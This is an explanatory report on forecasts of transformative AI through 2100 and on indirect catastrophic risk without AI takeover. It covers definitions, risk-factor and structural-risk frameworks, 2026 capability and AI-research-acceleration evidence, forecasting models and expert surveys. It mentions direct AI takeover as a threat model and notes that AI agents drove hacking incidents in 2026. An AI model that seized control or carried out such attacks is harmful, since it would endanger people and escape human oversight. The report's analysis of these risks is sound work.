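# Transformative AI timelines over the next century and the catastrophic risk that can build up without an AI takeover

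## What transformative AI, takeover and indirect risk mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, forecasters and governments argue about when it will arrive, and about whether AI adds to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe before then, or without any AI system taking control from humans. Estimates of the arrival date range from within a few years to the end of the century or later. Forecasters usually give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI appears. Its 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Weaker systems are already used in software, research, policing and military targeting, so the risk of catastrophe can be studied without first settling when transformative AI will arrive.

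The arrival date of transformative AI still matters to indirect risk. A long wait gives weaker systems more years to do damage, and even a small yearly risk adds up over decades. It also changes the world in which transformative AI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty. If transformative AI came in 2028, the US president and leading companies would probably be the same as today, and the technology much the same. By 2035 the leading companies could be different, unemployment could have reached double digits and China might have invaded Taiwan. People would also have had longer to build institutions and fields of research that could help, so Ord does not treat a late date as good or bad news in itself.

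### Where the threshold for transformative AI lies

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for a philanthropic funder that was about to make AI risk a priority. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

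- AI systems can perform, without human help, every function of the scientists who develop some other technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of its wages, at a cost close to that of human workers.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

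Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, later published a note because most readers had misunderstood how large a change the definition requires, often taking it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The industrial revolution is hard to date, however, because a footnote suggests that its effects may have been close to guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to appear. The effects of AI could likewise become close to guaranteed years before they showed up in statistics.

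Ord uses a different kind of threshold. He first describes transformative AI loosely, as the point of civilisational change, and gives examples such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with human ones), that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. For his own timeline, which has a median year of 2038, he requires both that the AI be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and that it be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A perfectly obedient system can meet the first condition, which concerns only what the AI could do, while the second depends on what is actually happening in laboratories and industry.

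A third bar comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and practised forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The panel's version requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's footnote sets the bar somewhat differently, at "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, so the threshold behind the panel's dates is somewhat loose.

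A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. One that greatly accelerated drug discovery and materials science but could not run a law office might meet Karnofsky's definition and fail the panel's test. Another could pass the panel's test on release but not meet Ord's definition until researchers had put it to work and the pace of science had doubled. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use "transformative AI" more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine, well below what Karnofsky had in mind.

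The choice of threshold can move a forecast by decades, even among the same respondents. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Its survey asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 50% of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. The first and last answers are 40 years apart, so two forecasters whose dates differ by that much may only be using different definitions.

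### Catastrophe, takeover and risk factors

A global catastrophe harms a large share of humanity but may leave it able to recover, whereas an existential catastrophe makes recovery impossible. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the second idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, permanent stagnation, a collapse with no recovery, and a lasting dystopia. A pandemic that killed one person in five would be a global catastrophe, but whether it was also an existential one would depend on what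 the survivors managed to rebuild, perhaps over centuries.

In a direct takeover, AI systems themselves seize control from humans. Much of the literature on existential risk from AI concerns this case, and Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. Indirect risk is catastrophic risk that AI raises through weapons, conflict, dependence or institutions without any AI system taking over. It includes a coup by a general who uses AI, because a human ends up in charge, and a war that starts because AI made a rival's missiles easier to find.

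Ord's concept of a risk factor makes it possible to analyze indirect risk. A risk factor is a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the ability to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. The standard example is war between great powers. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it would draw money into inventing worse ones. A list of only the direct ways humanity might end would omit great-power war and so miss a large part of the danger.

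Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the concept to AI. They hypothesize that effects researchers have already documented, above all on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens and on the security of information, can magnify the familiar sources of existential risk even without AGI. They map plausible causal paths but assign them no probabilities. They acknowledge that AI might also help humanity considerably in dealing with its dangers, but they set those benefits aside, so the net effect on risk remains open. Under a related hypothesis that extends this idea, many smaller harms could accumulate into a collapse without one decisive event.

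### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Discussions of AI risk long divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious intent, such as faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a self-guided bomb. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step of the causal chain, the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. They used the term structural risk for the harm a technology can do by changing the incentives of everyone around it, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

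Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that many participants entered defensively. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to strike back. If AI made it much easier to sift sensor data and track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared for its weapons would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting that followed might not involve AI, but AI would have made it more likely. They presented this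 scenario as an illustration and left open how plausible it is.

They use a counterfactual to tell structure from misuse and accident. If stopping one malicious user or making one engineer more careful would have largely prevented the harm, then misuse or accident describes it well. If the level of risk would have stayed about the same, the explanation lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

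Structure in turn affects how people build and deploy AI. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

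The Uber case is also hard to classify under these labels. Nobody meant to kill anyone, so "misuse" does not fit, but "accident" sounds too innocent for a brake that people had deliberately disabled. Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a similar difficulty under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. One understood the post's author to believe that much of the existential risk from AI, perhaps most of it, comes from negligence, which sits between the two categories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that "accident" need not excuse anybody, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault. The three terms work best as ways of looking at a single event, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe call them perspectives. A direct takeover, for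 instance, would be an accident from the developer's point of view, and a race between developers could still explain why nobody caught the fault in time.

### Near-term, mid-term and long-term AI

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are actively building with a clear path to deployment. He defined long-term AI as having at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI as lying in between. Baum listed six scales for drawing these lines, including calendar time, certainty and urgency. He chose feasibility for the near term and capability for the long term.

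The labels therefore do not correspond to calendar dates. Some of the US Air Force's B-52H bombers may fly into the 2050s, and a 2020 algorithm still running on board would be near-term AI by this definition. Human-level AI would be "long-term" even if it arrived early. The labels also depend on when they are applied. Baum set the boundaries based on the state of AI in 2019 and 2020, and some systems that had no clear development path then are now on sale.

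Baum wanted a middle category partly to reduce conflict between people who care about AI's present harms and people who worry about superhuman systems. The second group also has reason to care about the middle period, because that is when developers will design and build whatever human-level AI follows. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that the split between near-term and long-term describes the disagreement. They argued that researchers differ along four separate dimensions, which a single near-to-long scale conflates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that the terms have critics but keep them because they find them useful when precisely defined. For questions of indirect risk, the most useful term is intermediate AI, meaning systems that exist now or are in clear reach and that fall short of transformative AI.

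### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The upper boundary of that category is already unclear. In an essay for Forethought, Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current frontier systems should count as AGI. He sets the bar a bit higher but calls the point debatable.

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the best horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and by May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months across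 models released since 2019, and more recent estimates are about four months. But equal multiples do not mean equal progress, because Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and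 Google's data on their own use of AI that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

AI is also doing more of the work in AI research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that scores on the company's benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 (the 95% confidence interval), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as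 assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. More evidence is public in cybersecurity, where AI agents drove several high-profile hacking incidents during 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a voluntary global slowdown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

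## Forecasting models that look a century ahead

Task lengths and research speeds in 2026 describe only a few years of progress. A forecast to 2100 must also account for what drives AI progress and when that driver will weaken. Since 2020 researchers have compared computers with brains, counted the field's years without success, multiplied the chances of separate steps, and extrapolated from past economic growth or the performance of AI systems. Their forecasts range from 2027 to beyond 2100. Much of the spread comes from one or two numbers that each author had to guess, and some of those guesses have already proved wrong.

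### Biological anchors

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known long-range forecast. Cotra assumed that developers would keep training AI systems by trial and error with ever more computing power. She estimated when someone could afford enough of it to train a system that does the hardest things humans do. She measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ of them.

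Nobody knows how many operations a transformative system would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology and spread her confidence over six of them.

| Anchor | What it uses as a guide | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale model trained on tasks that take a person seconds | 20% |
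| Neural network, medium horizon | The same model, trained on tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, trained on tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first nervous systems | 10% |

She kept the other 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

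The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate of the computation needed for training. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second for roughly 10⁹ seconds, a childhood takes 10²⁴ operations, only ten times as many as training GPT-3. Cotra adjusted this figure upwards because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts it at 10⁴⁵ operations, while other summaries put it nearer 10⁴¹.

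The neural-network anchors get most of the weight in the biological anchors forecast. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* explains that the computation needed for training depends on the size of the model and on how long each attempt at the task takes. Cotra set the size at ten times a human brain, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient. A million attempts at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million attempts at a one-second task, so the assumed task length changes the estimate by many orders of magnitude. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step. Technical reviewers most disputed how far the hardest human tasks break down in this way. Together, the anchors put the requirement near 10³⁵ operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude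 above GPT-3. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that such a training run would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth.

Three trends then increase "effective compute". Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more operations. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Companies also spend more on their largest training run, up to $1 trillion and beyond in Cotra's projections. Multiplying the yearly growth factors of the three trends gives the yearly growth in effective compute, and the forecast date is the year when the largest affordable run reaches the required size.

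*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of Cotra's report, gives her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own summary in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* rounds this to 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These are dates by which somebody could afford the training run, and building the system and putting it to work would take longer. According to the review, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in about 22 years, which would mean 2042. Her median was a decade later, which fits her assumption that spending could not keep rising so fast once it took a noticeable share of a large country's output.

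### What the anchors got wrong

The main criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It is an invented dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount the brain uses is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. He also expected researchers to find a cheaper method long before the expensive one became affordable, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late as well as badly founded. In the dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy answers that the estimate could still serve as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky later defended the model similarly, as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

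In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. The main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She had first imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest.

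Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, added a term in 2023 for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's measurements. They had come close on spending and chip prices, but algorithms had improved about threefold a year, not the 1.3-fold or so they expected. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate the same twelve orders of magnitude take under twelve years, and when Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured numbers, it gave 2030.

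Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the component she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Even without that adjustment, halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Frontier AI had more room for improvement than an old image benchmark.

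So far, progress has come from scaling up computation, as Cotra assumed, and the new method that Yudkowsky thought might bring AI sooner has not appeared. But he was right that her dates were too late. More importantly, she spread probability widely over the compute required but treated the growth rates as fixed, a flaw that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the dates that many forecasters now treat as their median. A rerun that gives 2030 still depends on the same guesses about brains, so it doesn't independently confirm that date.

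### A prior from seventy years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had earlier estimated the chance of AGI without evidence about brains or chips, using little more than the fact that people have tried to build it for decades and failed. The model treats the field as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or does not. The simplest version counts one trial a year from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes these as Bernoulli trials, meaning that every trial has the same chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, and each failure lowers the estimate of it.

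The user has to supply the chance that the very first year would have succeeded, written 1/k. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n), so the chance of another failure is (k + n − 1)/(k + n). To get the chance of m failures in a row, multiply the successive fractions. Each denominator cancels the numerator of the next fraction, which leaves a short formula:

P(success within m more years) = 1 − (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1)

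Davidson's central value for the first-year chance was 1/300, which he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals in science and technology. With k = 300, n = 70 for the years from 1956 to 2026, and m = 74 to reach 2100, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 1 − 369/443, or about 17%. The chance for the next year alone is 1/370. The chance by 2100 rises to 30% if k is 100 and falls to 6% if k is 1,000. Laplace's rule of succession corresponds to k = 2 and gives 51%, but it implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year.

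Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) counts trials in researcher-years and in the computation used to develop AI, as well as in calendar years. Researcher-years and computation were growing quickly, so counting them puts many more trials in the near future. From 2020, the yearly rule with k = 300 gives about 4% by 2036, while the report's central estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100, the report gives 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

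The yearly rule leaves out everything researchers have learned about how close they are to AGI. It would assign the same probability to a field that had made no progress in seventy years and one that was nearly finished. In 2020 the formula gave an 18% chance of AGI by 2100. In 2026 it gives 17%, even though AI has gone from GPT-3 to agents that can do several hours of programming. The record to 2026 barely tests the prior, because no single year could count heavily against it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch's summary, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, raised the more basic objection that the idea of a "first trial" has no clear meaning. This seems fair, since k is a judgement about how hard AGI looked in 1956. The prior is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but anyone who follows the field in 2026 has other information.

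### Forecasts from economic growth

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation to a much longer record, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over most of that period, growth sped up as the economy became larger. If that pattern continued, output would reach infinity at a finite date, for which Roodman's median estimate was 2047. He took this as evidence that steady growth of a few per cent a year is a poor guide to the very long run, not as a forecast of an infinite economy.

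The mechanism behind this was a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop stopped when richer families began having fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked whether AI could restart it. If machines can replace researchers and workers, extra output can buy more machines, which produce more ideas and more output. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years, compared with about 23 years at the more familiar 3%.

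Critics answer that growth in the richest countries has stayed roughly steady for more than a century, even as electricity and computers spread. They also argue that new ideas get harder to find, and that a few tasks machines can't do could hold back the rest of the economy. Davidson took these objections seriously but still thought explosive growth was plausible this century.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) has three linked parts. The first translates computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do, the second translates automated tasks into output, and the third has investors choose how much to spend on chips based on the returns they expect. The returns pay for more chips. Under its standard settings, GATE produces growth far beyond anything on record and much more investment in AI than companies were making when Epoch released it. Epoch offers the model as a way to explore assumptions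 and warns against reading its numbers literally.

World output was still growing at about 3% a year in the mid-2020s. This is some evidence against Roodman's curve, which would require growth to accelerate sharply within two decades and which already overestimated growth in recent decades. It is little evidence for or against Davidson's argument or GATE, because both describe what happens once AI can do most work. They are more useful for judging how fast the world would change after that point than for predicting when it will come.

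### Multiplying the steps

A much lower number came from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They listed ten things that would all have to happen and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- Researchers invent the necessary algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%).
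- The cost of running an AI falls below $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work (16%).
- Industry learns to build cheap, good robots in large numbers (60%).
- Production of chips and electric power expands enormously (46%).
- Five kinds of disruption fail to derail the process: regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depression (95%).

The first five multiply to about 1%. Avoiding all five disruptions has a chance of about 38%, and the product of everything is 0.4%.

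Yudkowsky has called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate a long chain of steps tend to give each one a moderate probability, because a very high one feels overconfident, and enough moderate probabilities always multiply to nearly zero. They also find it hard to imagine fully the world in which the earlier steps succeeded. If researchers already had algorithms that learned faster than people, investors would pour money into chips and robots, and those steps would look much likelier than they do today. The ten steps above average about 58% each. At 75% each, the chain would give 5.6%, and at 90% it would give 35%. A chain also assumes only one route to the goal, so it leaves out worlds that get there without one of the steps.

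The estimate is easier to defend than its critics sometimes allow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their probabilities explicitly conditional and set a high bar by requiring AGI to do almost all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below human cost. Forecasts that concentrate on software tend to skip robots, power plants and chip factories. Evidence from 2026 mainly concerns the early steps in their estimate. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, better algorithms, faster learning and cheaper operation will tend to arrive together, which strengthens the case that 0.4% was too low.

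### Extrapolating task length

Task length was the most disputed quantity in Cotra's model, and METR has since made it measurable. The projected time until AI reaches a target length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the current length and the target. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, that serious self-improvement would begin once AI reaches task lengths of a few weeks to a few months.

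In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos preview managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. Reaching one working month, about 167 hours, would take just under six doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in the spring of 2028, and at METR's original seven months, in the autumn of 2029.

Naam objects to the forecasts' starting point. In the company data he relies on, AI reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his correction for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the latest models reach 30 or 40 hours. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, task length would have to double more than nine times to reach one month. That would happen in late 2029 if each doubling took four months and in early 2032 if each took seven. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up a hundredfold error in about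 seven doublings. His stronger claim is that task lengths inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, a one-time correction to the forecasts would not be enough, though five months is a short period for judging a trend.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, came to distrust time horizons for a different reason. Its model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to that point, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last. In August 2026 the group therefore added two methods, one that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and one that extrapolates coding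 uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The uplift method forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder from three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed of about twenty times. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The estimate of current speed is the weak point. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times in an internal survey, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030.

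All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views.

### Forecasts after METR's November report

The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the spring Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

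Using METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. When they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra, now at METR, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation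 implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

If a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, something is wrong with either the model or the observation. METR's estimate could be wrong. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark data give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae also reports METR's own warnings that the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs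 appears to explain much of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks forecasters are right to move towards earlier dates but worries that some are going too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That looks easier to defend than the group's forecast, because much of the change rests on a single report whose best evidence Anthropic redacted. It is still a very high probability for one year, and Davidson's prior would give AGI less than a 0.3% chance.

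### Why the probability thins out later

The same forecast can treat 2027 as a plausible arrival date for transformative AI and give a substantial chance that it won't arrive before 2050, because the inputs to AI progress are growing at a rate that can't last. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and spending on it rises 2.5-fold a year. It would pass $1 trillion in under eight years, and about five years later it would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Long before then, investors would need revenue on a matching scale, and chip factories and power stations would have to grow at the same speed. Companies can also train for longer, but a run that takes years produces an outdated model. The number of skilled researchers can't double every year for long either. Once this growth slows, progress would depend on cheaper chips and on the algorithmic improvements that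 a slower-growing workforce could find.

This affects the hazard rate, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. While inputs multiply every year, developers keep trying new ranges of computing power. When input growth slows, they try a smaller new range each year, and the hazard rate falls. Cotra's 2022 dates imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year between 2036 and 2040 and about 2% a year in the 2040s. Readers questioned such a steep drop. She replied that the spending boom could not last without transformative AI to pay for it. One reader accepted this but argued that the hazard rate should fall more gradually because nobody knows when the boom will end.

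In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made a forecast with a similar shape over a much shorter period. The group's model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His figures imply a chance of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the following five years, for each year that begins without an Automated Coder. He left the remaining 20% for after January 2035, with no end date. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, forecasters may become less certain about the date if AI seems to be arriving later than expected, because the probability then spreads over years in which compute and labour grow more slowly.

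The strongest argument against a falling yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is that AI systems may do more and more of the research. Algorithms could then keep improving quickly even after spending levels off, and the yearly chance could rise. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. The disagreement is therefore about whether automated research becomes powerful before money, chips and electricity run short. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence for the early dates, while Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google are evidence for a longer wait.

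A moratorium, or a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips, could lengthen the tail further by moving probability from the next few years into later decades. Cotra did not try to model outside events that halt AI research, and since August the AI Futures Project has assumed in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as technology allows. Estimating the likely date, rather than the earliest feasible one, therefore requires adjusting both sets of numbers for the chance of such delays.

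## What surveys and forecasting panels expect by 2100

Every timeline model depends on a few numbers that its builder had to guess. Forecasters can instead ask many people for a date and take the median. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2016, surveying machine-learning scientists, specialists in catastrophic risk, and people with a good record of predicting political events. Their medians for advanced AI range from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from how the researchers worded the question.

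### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is especially useful because the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people who made accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments). In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, using a demanding definition: a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

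Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated the year, assuming this happens. The median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts consider 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the chance of AGI by each date under that assumption gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-chance date is around 2057 rather than 2050. This is rough, because the medians for the two answers may come from different people.

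In the same wave, panelists also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of change at least as large as agriculture brought, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. Averages exceed medians when a minority gives very high numbers, which may explain part of the difference. Some experts may also expect AI to transform the world before it beats top professionals at every office job.

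Opinions moved only slowly among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the institute's questions in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

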